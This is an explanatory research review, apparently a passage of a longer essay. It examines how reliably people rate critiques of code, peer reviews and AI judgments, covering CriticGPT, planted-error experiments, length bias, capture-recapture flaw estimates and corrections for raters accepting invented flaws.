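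The raters prepared a checklist before they read the comments. For each change to a program, a language model first produced a list of claims about what the change did and what it might lead to. The raters marked each claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, using the source files and the web. They deleted the bad claims and added any that the model had missed. Then they added warnings from software that detects unused variables, overlong functions and similar problems, and removed any items that seemed unnecessary. Finally, they read the comments and marked which items on the list each one addressed.

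They used a codebook, a set of rules with examples, to turn these links into marks. A comment gets 5 for comprehensiveness if it covers practically the whole list, 3 if it covers about half and 2 if it covers at least one item. Conciseness depends on how much of the comment relates to anything on the list. The relevance mark has to fall between the other two.

One of the codebook's examples is a change to the format of an error message, with four claims on the list. The comment says that a `%s` in the message is redundant and that an `indent=4` elsewhere is unnecessary. Only the `%s` remark matches a claim. By the codebook's rules of thumb, the comment would get about 3 for conciseness, because half of it is on the list, and 2 for comprehensiveness, because it covers one of the four claims. Two trained people could easily give the same marks. Without the list, each would first have to decide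 what a complete review should mention, and the contractors in the CriticGPT study had trouble with that.

These alphas are also high partly because Naik and colleagues kept revising the guidelines and stopped only once agreement was high. The limits on relevance helped too, since raters who agree on the other two marks have little room left to differ on relevance.

The comments also varied greatly in quality. They came from nine automatic systems and from human reviewers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. One system looked up the most similar change in its records and returned the comment written for that change. Over the full set of ratings, it averaged 1.1 out of 5 for conciseness, while GPT-3.5 averaged 3.6. Raters can easily agree that a comment about different code is useless. Such comments raise alpha because they increase the disagreement that shuffled ratings would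 produce. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study compared critiques that were often closer in quality, so their task was harder in this respect too.

### Length

People also give higher marks to longer critiques, even when the extra length adds no information. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as text. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 people, none of whom had handled these papers at the conference, to rate either an original review or its padded version.

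The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on the seven-point scale. The effect was 0.58 among ordinary reviewers and 0.39 among the more senior meta-reviewers, but only 124 meta-reviewers took part, so seniority may not have reduced the effect.

Padding had its largest effect on coverage, the rating of how fully a review deals with everything it should. It raised coverage scores by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for understanding, evidence and constructiveness. This makes sense because a long review with something written in every box seems to leave out less.

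Length is harder to interpret when the longer critique also contains more substance. In CriticGPT's training data for code with planted bugs, model critiques averaged 310 tokens (words or parts of words), while human critiques averaged 126. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also to contain nitpicks or invented flaws. They told contractors to favour concise critiques in the overall rating, but didn't compare padded and unpadded versions, so it's unclear how well the instruction worked.

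### Personal stake

Authors' opinions of a review depend heavily on whether it recommends accepting their paper. At NeurIPS, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, after controlling for the reviews' length and quality. That difference is two and a half times the effect of padding a review. To control for quality, they used ratings from people other than the authors. Earlier studies found the same pattern but didn't rule out that reviewers who recommend rejection write worse reviews.

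The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT also had a stake, which may be why they rated their own critiques more highly than independent raters did. Adding a second rater with the same stake does not solve this, because both may be biased in the same direction, as when two co-authors of a rejected paper agree that its harshest review was terrible.

This makes the AAAI-26 survey of authors and committee members hard to interpret. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews better at identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points they hadn't considered (0.61) and being thorough (0.48). They rated AI reviews worse at avoiding undue emphasis on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and technical errors of their own (0.22).

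Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If the headline differences pool all the responses, they partly compare authors' opinions of human reviewers with committee members' opinions of the AI. But resentment of human reviewers can't fully explain authors' stronger preference for AI reviews, because authors rated AI reviews as more thorough whether or not their papers had been accepted.

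Length may explain some of the AI reviews' lead on thoroughness. Respondents complained in written comments that the AI reviews were too long. In Goldberg and colleagues' study, padding reviews raised their marks for coverage by 0.83 on a scale of the same width, more than the AI reviews' lead of 0.48 on thoroughness. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two questions are not identical and the padding nearly tripled the length of the reviews.

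Respondents also knew which reviews came from the AI, and few authors took part. They gave 575 ratings of AI reviews, about one for every 40 AI reviews the conference produced. The survey is good evidence of how respondents felt about AI reviews, but it doesn't show whether two people would have given the same review the same marks.

### More accurate or only more alike

A tighter rubric can make raters more accurate if it gives them information they lacked, as the reference flaw does. A contractor who would never have noticed the planted bug can now see that a critique missed it and correctly mark the critique down. But the reference flaw covers only that bug, so two contractors who rely on it could agree that a critique is complete even though it missed the error in `reverse_list`.

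Kuznetsov and colleagues' new guidelines raise agreement mostly by making the question easier. A review can earn full marks for substantiveness by discussing novelty, methods, evaluation and writing at enough length, even if it overlooks a fatal mistake in the method. Raters don't need to know what is wrong with the paper to apply this rule, which is probably a large part of why they agree. Scoring substantiveness this way is useful for finding superficial reviews, but it is a poor substitute for asking whether a review missed something serious.

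There is also little sign that the new ratings are more accurate. Kuznetsov and colleagues compared human ratings with an automatic score based on features like length, requests to the authors and references to parts of the paper. Over the 100 reviews in the sample, the score's correlation with ratings of overall quality was about 0.6 for Ebrahimi and colleagues' original ratings and 0.5 for the new ones. The automatic score is a rough proxy, so this doesn't show that the new ratings are worse, but agreement rose without any visible improvement on the only outside measure available.

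CRScore's codebook goes further, because none of its three marks depends on whether a comment is correct. In the example about the error message, the raters only need to notice that the comment mentions the `%s`. They would give the same marks if the `%s` were essential and removing it would break the program. Naik and colleagues argue that the list did not bias the raters toward the paper's own automatic score, because the raters had corrected the list and a GPT-based judge that never saw it matched the human ratings even better. This reasonably answers the concern about bias, but it doesn't address whether the marks measure the right thing.

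Comments that human reviewers had written on GitHub averaged 2.1 out of 5 for relevance, while GPT-3.5's averaged 2.9. Some of the human comments were poor or depended on files that the raters didn't have, but the marks may also understate how useful others were. A programmer reviewing a colleague's work often raises just the one point that matters, and the codebook gives such a comment a low mark for comprehensiveness unless the list of points to cover is very short.

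A critic trained on consistent ratings can also learn to neglect whatever those ratings leave out. Contractors agreed well about planted bugs, but McAleese and colleagues found that a version of CriticGPT trained mostly on those bugs learned to omit many types of error that were rare among them. On naturally occurring bugs, this version could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, although its criticisms were more often correct.

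Researchers can test how accurately people judge critiques by planting flaws in a piece of work and asking people to rate critiques of it without showing them the list of flaws. Goldberg and colleagues describe an early experiment at a medical journal, in which researchers wrote a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, collected peer reviews of it and asked editors to rate those reviews. The editors' ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each reviewer had reported.

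## Real flaws that raters miss

A rater can mark a critique down for leaving out a flaw only if the rater knows about that flaw. Suppose a program has five flaws and a critique points out two. The rater knows about those two and one more. To the rater, the critique seems to cover two of three flaws, or 67%, when it covers two of five, or 40%.

Let c be the number of real flaws that the critique points out, u the number of other flaws that the rater knows about, and N the total number of flaws in the answer. To the rater, the critique seems to cover c / (c + u) of the flaws, but it covers c / N. Because c + u can't be larger than N, a rater's ignorance can make the critique look more complete than it is, but never less. A rater who knows of no flaws beyond those in the critique will think it covers everything, whatever N is. Careless raters therefore tend to give higher marks for comprehensiveness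 than careful ones.

Rating several critiques of the same answer together helps a little. If one of CriticGPT's four critiques points out a bug that the contractor overlooked, the contractor can check it and mark down the other three for missing it. But if all four miss the bug, comparing them won't reveal it.

### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders and colleagues measured how often people miss a serious flaw that is known to exist. OpenAI's labellers wrote questions about a text, such as what a story's setting is, and answered each with a short summary. Some also wrote a second summary that was deliberately misleading. It had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that readers would take a long time to spot. For example, it could contradict something the text only implies, or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The labeller then wrote down the intended flaws, usually just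 one.

Other labellers, who hadn't seen the text before, wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could. The texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. The labellers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. They were also told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so some may have skipped the passage that exposed the flaw.

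Some labellers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a model, which had ranked them by predicted helpfulness. These labellers could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it. Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques, so even with help they missed it more often than not. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points. The 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

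The experiment needed planted flaws because the number of criticisms alone can't show whether help makes people more accurate. Saunders and colleagues also tested summaries that the model had written normally. Labellers working alone criticised 54% of these and gave them an average of 5.6 out of 7 for quality, while labellers with help criticised 78% and gave them 4.9. The model's critiques may have revealed real flaws, or they may have led people to criticise good summaries. Asking more people to check the criticisms wouldn't settle this, because they could overlook the same flaws or fall for the same bad arguments. When a labeller plants a flaw in a summary, the flaw certainly exists, and that labeller can easily tell whether someone else's criticism describes it.

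The labellers who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each of the other labellers' criticisms was valid. They accepted 73% of the criticisms from people working alone and 71% from people with help. With help, the average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The number of invalid criticisms, calculated from these figures, also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Help therefore added about one invalid criticism for every two valid ones.

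These verdicts are less certain than the intended flaws, because a summary's author can misjudge its other flaws. The labellers also raised 0.18 valid new criticisms per summary when working alone and 0.24 with help. "New" presumably means that the author hadn't already listed them. If so, even people who deliberately wrote flawed summaries didn't list all the flaws in them.

Saunders and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate how comprehensive a critique was, but a rater who has to say whether a critique missed something serious must do the same kind of search. Suppose that a critique leaves out m serious flaws and that the rater notices each one independently with probability d. The chance that the rater notices none of them, and so calls the critique complete, is

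(1 − d)^m.

If d, the chance that a rater notices any one omitted flaw, is 27%, raters will approve 73% of critiques that leave out one serious flaw, 39% of those that leave out three and 15% of those that leave out six. Such raters would be fairly good at catching critiques that miss almost everything, but they would usually approve a critique that misses the only fatal error in otherwise sound work.

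### Bugs that contractors overlook

McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test on code, asking contractors to review programs that contained planted bugs and write their own critiques. The contractors were experienced with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline any task but declined only 4%, typically because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken, so they rarely did so because a task was too hard.

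The contractors caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates only in a chart. Other contractors produced these rates by comparing each critique with a description of the planted bug. Raters agreed on this judgment more than on any other.

The choice of bugs doesn't explain why the contractors did worse, because if anything it should have counted against the models. The people who planted the bugs were supposed to get each one past an AI critic, but they didn't have to get it past a human reviewer. CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on bugs like these, but ChatGPT had only a prompt and still caught many more bugs than the contractors did.

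McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and give three main reasons for the gap, in order of importance. The contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked the knowledge the code required, and some bugs were hard to spot. If the number of comments matters most, the contractors may have been able to find more bugs than they did. A reviewer who finds one convincing problem may well stop looking, while a model that lists several possible problems has more chances to include the planted bug. The models also nitpicked and invented flaws much more often than the contractors did.

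The models are from 2024, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the contractors' own performance doesn't depend on which model they are compared with. McAleese and colleagues point out that some people could surely beat these models. But the contractors were a representative sample of the experienced people who produced training data for ChatGPT and CriticGPT, so they are the right group to test for judging how reliable that data is.

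McAleese and colleagues report that contractors wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than without it. Contractors from the same pool rated comprehensiveness. For any bug other than the reference flaw, the raters had to rely on the same skills with which contractors had missed many planted bugs in 50 minutes. The ratings are therefore good evidence about the known bugs, but weaker evidence that the critiques left out nothing else.

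### Answers rated "flawless"

Raters also miss flaws that nobody planted. McAleese and colleagues took a large set of answers, mostly not code, from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". A version of CriticGPT critiqued each answer, and whenever the critique claimed a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

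The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT is at all good at finding flaws, the answers it criticises contain more flaws than average, so people would mark down more of them even without seeing its critiques. The difference between the two figures is therefore not good evidence that critiques make people four times as likely to notice a serious flaw.

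How much this matters depends on how often CriticGPT claims a problem. If it claims one in a quarter of "flawless" answers, reviewers with critiques would mark down 24% of that quarter, or 6% of all the answers, which is the same as the rate without critiques. If it claims a problem in every answer, the two samples are alike and the fourfold difference stands. McAleese and colleagues found that the choice of answers does affect the result. People were more likely to find a problem when they started with answers whose critiques the reward model had scored highly.

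The 24% may also be too high, because a critique can persuade a reviewer that an answer has a flaw it doesn't have. The 6% is a poor estimate of how many "flawless" answers have serious flaws, because a second contractor working alone may overlook the same flaw as the first. If second contractors notice a serious flaw one time in three and never report one that isn't there, 6% marked down means that 18% of the answers have serious flaws.

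McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT identified hundreds of errors in answers that contractors had called flawless. ChatGPT was trained on data of this kind, so its training could have treated flawed answers as perfect. For a fair comparison of reviewers with and without CriticGPT's critiques, researchers would need to assign the answers it criticised at random to the two groups and confirm the flaws independently.

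### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals tested reviewers with planted errors long before language models could write critiques. In an experiment published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group didn't know it was in an experiment, so the low average isn't just a reaction to being tested.

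*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ*. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three medical research papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, meaning that the trial had not assigned patients to treatments fairly by chance. This is serious because one group may have been healthier from the start. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error, but fewer than 40% of the others did. The reviewers who didn't recommend rejection also found fewer errors overall. Many of them may have been satisfied with the paper because they had missed its errors, and a rater may be satisfied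 with a critique for the same reason.

Training reviewers in person or giving them a self-study package had only a small effect on how many errors they found. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training and similar measures for peer reviewers and also concluded that training may improve error detection only slightly.

Reviewers differed more than chance would explain. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all the reviewers had been equally likely to notice any given error, and had noticed each one independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers must therefore have been more skilled or thorough than others, and a rater's opinion of whether a critique is complete probably depends a good deal on who the rater is.

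These experiments count the errors that reviewers reported, which can be fewer than they noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer who had received a paper with eight planted errors recalled telling the *BMJ* that it had several fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the journal wanted more. This was a sensible way to review a hopeless paper, but the experiment's results would make it look as if the reviewer had missed the rest. A rater who notices an error without reporting it can still give a lower score to a critique that leaves it out. The journal figures may therefore exaggerate how many errors a rater would miss, though it is hard to know by how much.

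People may also stop looking after finding a few errors, however many there are. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial. If that is the average per reader, each found about two. This is close to the averages of two to three in the journal experiments, which had only eight or nine major errors. The tasks were different, so this may be a coincidence. But if people usually stop after two or three errors, they will miss a larger share of the flaws in worse work, and overrate critiques of it by more.

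Asking about particular flaws seems to help. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test on 119 real clinical trial reports, with no planted errors. Each of 119 early-career researchers used an online tool to check one report for eight kinds of essential information and for an undisclosed change in what the trial set out to measure. They classified an average of 6.39 of these nine points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual peer review. Random guessing would average 4.5, so the usual process did only a little better than chance.

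However, the correct answers came from two other reviewers, so any problem they both missed counted as no problem. The points were also mostly about whether information was missing, which is easier to check than whether a method is sound. A checklist can remind raters to look for the kinds of flaw its writer thought of, but it helps little with other kinds.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

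Most work has no planted flaws, and nobody knows how many natural ones it has. Two raters who search it separately can still provide an estimate. Suppose that rater A finds six flaws, rater B finds five, and two flaws are on both lists. B found two of A's six flaws, or a third. If B finds a third of all flaws, then B's five flaws are a third of the total, so there are 15. As a formula, with n_A and n_B for the numbers found and m for the number in common, the estimate is

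N ≈ n_A × n_B / m = 6 × 5 / 2 = 15.

The two lists contain nine different flaws between them, so an estimated six remain that neither rater found. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a new catch has marks.

The method also works if one of the lists comes from a critique. Suppose a critique points out six real flaws, and a rater who hasn't read it finds five, two of which are in the critique. The critique covers six of the nine known flaws, or 67%, but only 40% of the estimated total of 15. The 40% is also the share of the flaws the rater found that the critique points out, two out of five, so there is no need to calculate the total first.

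This works only if the rater searches before reading the critique. A rater who reads it first will list its six flaws as well as the three that it missed. The rater's list then has nine flaws, six of them shared with the critique, and the formula gives 6 × 9 / 6 = 9, which is just the number of flaws already known.

Small numbers make the estimate very uncertain. If raters A and B had shared one flaw instead of two, the estimate would be 30, and if they had shared three, it would be 10. Invented flaws usually inflate the estimate, because two people are unlikely to invent the same one. If one of B's five flaws is invented, the estimate should be 6 × 4 / 2 = 12.

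A more serious problem is that some flaws are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose a paper has 30 flaws, of which ten are obvious and 20 are subtle. Each rater notices an obvious flaw half the time and a subtle one 5% of the time. On average, each finds five obvious flaws and one subtle one. Both raters find about 2.55 of the same flaws, nearly all of them obvious, so the estimate is about 6 × 6 / 2.55 = 14, less than half the real number. The raters agree on so many of the obvious flaws that they seem to have found a large share of the total.

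The same thing happens whenever flaws differ in difficulty and both raters find the same ones hard. If each rater notices flaw i with probability p_i, independently of the other, the estimate will be near

(Σp_i)² / Σp_i² = N / (1 + v²),

where v is the standard deviation of the probabilities divided by their mean. The estimate is right only if v is 0, which means that all the flaws are equally easy to notice. Otherwise it is too low. In the example v² is 1.125, which gives 30 / 2.125, or about 14.

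The estimate can be too high if the raters look for different things. A statistician and a chemist who review the same paper may find few flaws in common because each notices what the other would miss. But two contractors from the same pool, or two scientists from the same subfield, are more likely to find the same flaws hard to spot, so their estimate will probably be too low.

For the program with five flaws, the formula's estimate can be far too low. Suppose the rater found three flaws before reading the critique, and the critique points out only two of those three. The formula then gives 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 flaws in total. The rater and the critique both missed the other two, so no one can tell from the counts that they exist.

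More raters would help find flaws that each rater has a small chance of noticing. If each rater has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of 20 independent raters notices it is about 64%. But if only someone who knows a particular library can recognise a bug, hiring more contractors who don't know that library won't reveal it.

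## Invented flaws that raters accept

Raters also make false acceptances, meaning they approve criticisms of things that aren't wrong. Suppose a critique of the altered `n_lists` code claims that the function crashes when n is 0, but the function correctly returns an empty list. A rater who runs the code will find this out in seconds, but one who only reads the critique may find the claim plausible and approve it.

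Approving the complaint about the function's name is different, because the name isn't very descriptive. A rater who thinks this nitpick is important has misjudged only its significance. Exaggerated criticisms are harder to classify. A critique that claims the name `n_lists` will make the program impossible to maintain attributes a false consequence to a real flaw. Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, this criticism could count as correct and then lose marks for significance, while other researchers would count it as false.

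### Types of invented criticism

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) sort false claims in peer reviews into nine broad types. To test software that detects such claims, they collected reviews from two machine learning conferences and had a language model rewrite sentences to make them false. They count a claim as hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support it, so false praise counts too.

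The examples below are made-up criticisms of an imaginary paper about a spam filter. The filter correctly classified 94% of 2,000 emails from one company, compared with 90% for an older filter.

| Type | What is wrong with the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | It gives a different number from the paper | "The authors tested only 200 emails." |
| Entity | It names the wrong person or thing | "All the emails come from a university." |
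| False concatenation | It wrongly combines facts about different things | "The filter scored 94% on its own training emails." |
| Attribution failure | It credits the wrong source, or none | "The older filter's inventors already published this method." |
| Overgeneralisation | It is too broad for the evidence | "The filter can't handle short emails," when it misjudged a few |
| Reasoning error | It draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | "The gain is only four points, so it must be chance." |
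| Hyperbole | It exaggerates something true | "Using one company's emails makes the results worthless." |
| Temporal | It gets the time or the degree of certainty wrong | "The authors promised to release their code," when they wrote that they might |
| Context-based meaning | It misreads a word or phrase | "Many of the emails are about ham," which is the usual word for email that isn't spam |

Raters probably accept some of these types more often than others. Anyone can look up the number of emails in the paper, but a rater needs to know some statistics to see that a four-point gain on 2,000 emails is very unlikely to be chance. Lin and colleagues tested automatic detectors, not human raters, so their results don't show how large this difference is.

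Lin and colleagues had two experts compare 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024 with the papers, and the experts found 20 hallucinations, about one for every 58 reviews. Kim and colleagues' scientists rejected about 10% of individual criticisms by human reviewers. That is a far higher rate, since a review usually contains several criticisms. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Lin and colleagues' experts looked for claims that the paper didn't support, while Kim and colleagues' scientists also had to reject unclear criticisms. Lin and colleagues' experts may also have accepted some false claims.

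Software can already help with this kind of checking. A detector that Lin and colleagues trained flagged 272 of the 1,161 reviews, including all 20 with hallucinations, so more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, found 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only about three other reviews. Both checked for claims that conflict with the paper, though, so they could miss a criticism that is consistent with the paper but wrong about the subject.

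### How accepted inventions raise a critic's score

Researchers often score a critic by the share of its criticisms that raters approve. Let q be the share of its criticisms that describe real flaws, s the rate at which raters accept those, and f the rate at which they accept invented ones. Then

observed approval = qs + (1 − q)f.

The second term is the credit that the critic gets for its inventions. It can be large enough to put the wrong critic ahead:

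| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that describe real flaws (q) | 80% | 70% |
| Real ones that raters accept (s) | 90% | 90% |
| Invented ones that raters accept (f) | 30% | 60% |
| Accepted and real, as a share of all criticisms | 72% | 63% |
| Accepted but invented, as a share of all criticisms | 6% | 18% |
| Observed approval | 78% | 81% |

Critic B is less accurate than Critic A but scores higher because its invented flaws are more convincing. Among the criticisms that raters approve, 22% of B's are invented, compared with 8% of A's.

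This reversal happens only if raters treat the two critics differently. If they accepted 30% of the invented criticisms from both, B would score 72% and rank below A. In this example, B overtakes A only if raters accept more than half of its invented criticisms. That could happen if B cites line numbers or sounds more confident, or if it writes more, since people give higher marks to longer critiques even when the extra text adds nothing.

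If s and f are known, q follows from the observed approval:

q = (observed approval − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For critic B it gives (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 70%, which is right.

The correction needs values of s and f for these raters and this critic. A researcher who used critic A's f for critic B would get (0.81 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 85%, and B would still rank above A. To measure f, researchers have to mix criticisms they know are invented with the ordinary ones. They can write the invented criticisms themselves, but these may be more or less convincing than the critic's own. Or they can use criticisms from the critic that someone has already shown to be false. These are probably the easiest to see through, so the estimate of f will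 be too low and the critic will look more accurate than it is.

The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by s − f. With 1,000 criticisms from critic B, the 81% approval rate is uncertain by about 2.4 points either way. The estimate of q is uncertain by about 8 points, even if s and f are known exactly. If raters accept invented flaws as often as real ones, s − f is 0 and the approval rate contains no information about accuracy.

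Few studies of critiques report how often raters accept invented flaws, so their approval rates are hard to interpret. For example, Saunders and colleagues' labellers accepted 71% to 73% of other people's criticisms, but the share that was valid could have been higher or lower. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues' counts allow very different estimates of how many AI criticisms were wrong.

### Experts who checked an AI judge

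In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often experts notice that an AI's judgment is wrong. The AI judge, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten aspects by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores.

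Dong and colleagues replaced 34 of the AI's scores with wrong ones that were at least two points away. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They later discarded 8 of the altered scores as unsuitable, which left 26 planted errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they marked their agreement as 1 or 2. The other 56% include marks of 3, the middle of the scale, so the experts did not necessarily accept all of them. They also raised false alarms by giving a 1 or 2 to 10% of the AI's correct scores. A score counted as correct if it was unaltered and within one point of the reference score, so it could still be slightly wrong.

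Experts caught larger errors more often, objecting to 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. Four points is the largest possible error on a five-point scale, with a 5 changed to a 1 or the reverse, and experts still failed to object to nearly half of these scores.

The false alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose an AI judge gets 10% of its scores wrong and experts do as well as they did here. They would correctly object to 4.4% of all scores and wrongly object to 9%, so only about a third of their objections would be justified.

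Experts rarely changed their own ratings, whether or not the AI was right. They revised 17% of their ratings where the AI was correct and 21% where there was a planted error. Of the revisions on planted errors, 17% were "misdirected", meaning they moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. These made up only about 11 of 312 ratings, or less than 4%. Dong and colleagues also report that experts improved 16% of their ratings where the AI was correct, but that is a share of all ratings, so it isn't comparable with the 17% of revisions that were misdirected.

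A single researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, which could favour the AI. This probably had little effect on the main result, which was that a planted error received less agreement than a correct score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure barely changed when Dong and colleagues calculated the reference from the experts' first ratings instead.

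Most of the differences between judging these scores and judging a critique made the experts' task easier. The experts had already scored every video, so they could notice a planted error by comparing two numbers. Someone who rates a critique of a program usually has no earlier opinion about the line it criticises. Dong and colleagues also left out errors that experts couldn't verify from the video alone, while critiques often make claims that depend on outside knowledge. And if the AI's written reasons stayed the same when its score changed, the mismatch may have given some of the errors away, whereas an invented flaw normally comes with a supporting argument.

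However, a rater can often test a claim that a program crashes, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a video's pacing deserves a 2 or a 4. The overly harsh scores are the closest match to invented flaws because they make a video look worse than it is. Experts caught 40% of these and 51% of the overly generous scores. With only 26 planted errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

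The study also shows why raters may accept technical claims that they can't check. One biology video put DNA copying in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. That expert would probably have had as much trouble judging a false claim that the stage was wrong. Earlier studies that Dong and colleagues cite found that people rely too much on automated advice and that adding explanations doesn't reliably fix this.

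### False alarms on unaltered papers

Measuring how many flaws a critic invents is also hard, because someone has to decide which of its criticisms are false. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used language models and software to decide this. They collected 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and ran AI reviewers on copies with no planted errors. These copies could still contain natural errors, so a criticism wasn't automatically false.

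GPT-4.1 first picked out the clear claims of error in each review, leaving out tentative ones and ones open to interpretation. How the claims were checked then depended on their subject:

| Subject of the claim | What checked it |
|---|---|
| General issues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the paper in view |
| Citations | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the cited papers in view; Gemini 3.1 Pro broke ties |
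| Numbers | A Python calculation that GPT-4.1 set up |
| Mathematics | The mathematics module of Skepthical |

Skepthical, one of the twelve systems tested, is Zubeldia and colleagues' own AI reviewer. No humans took part in these decisions.

Each claim was classified as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the total number of claims, so ambiguous claims lower it. If a reviewer makes 100 claims, of which 5 are judged false and 20 ambiguous, its rate is 5%, although as many as 25 of the claims could be wrong.

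Two small open-weight models had the highest rates of false claims. The other reviewers were all below 9% on astrophysics, but their rates went up to 22.7% on machine learning. Skepthical had 2.8% on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning, or about three and four false claims. These low figures may partly reflect the checking method, since its mathematics module is unlikely to reject a claim it raised itself.

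Mathematical claims made up half of all the false positives. Among the frontier systems, 30% of mathematical claims in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were judged false, compared with 3% of claims about general issues. The AI reviewers may be much worse at checking equations than prose, but the module may also have wrongly rejected some valid claims.

The AI judges often disagreed about general issues. The correlation between any two of them ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when they decided whether a review had caught a planted error. For one paper, a human checked the decisions about planted errors and agreed with the judges on 127 of 132. Nobody made the same check for false positives, where the judges were less consistent. If the judges accept the same false arguments that the reviewers do, the real rates are higher.

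Even perfectly measured false-positive rates would only estimate 1 − q, not how many of the invented flaws a human rater would accept.

### Longer critiques catch more and invent more

Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues also found that models that invented bugs more often were more likely to catch real ones. Some of this is arithmetic. If each criticism has a 10% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a critique with two criticisms has a 19% chance of containing at least one invented flaw, and a critique with eight has a 57% chance.

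McAleese and colleagues used this to adjust CriticGPT. For each answer, they generated a number of possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages.

A larger modifier favours critiques that cover more of the answer, and these catch more bugs but also contain more inventions and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training other models. Testing this would have meant repeating all the data collection and training for each setting, which was too expensive.

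When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft, the contractors often deleted comments and often kept others unchanged. The finished critiques contained fewer invented flaws than CriticGPT's own, but more than those contractors wrote without help. The contractors probably recognized some of CriticGPT's inventions and accepted others, even though they could run the code. They may have accepted more than the study counted, because other contractors from the same pool decided which flaws were invented and could have believed the same ones.

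These results are from 2024, but Zubeldia and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models when they changed the instructions. They gave three models either a one-sentence request for a review, a 471-word prompt that listed the kinds of error to look for, or a 5,946-word prompt with detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the share of planted errors that each model caught and its false-positive rate on unaltered copies were:

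| Model | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% caught, 1.0% false | 52.5% caught, 19.3% false | 53.3% caught, 5.2% false |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% caught, 8.7% false | 68.9% caught, 17.1% false | 61.3% caught, 3.4% false |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% caught, 7.0% false | 20.9% caught, 27.3% false | 37.3% caught, 5.6% false |

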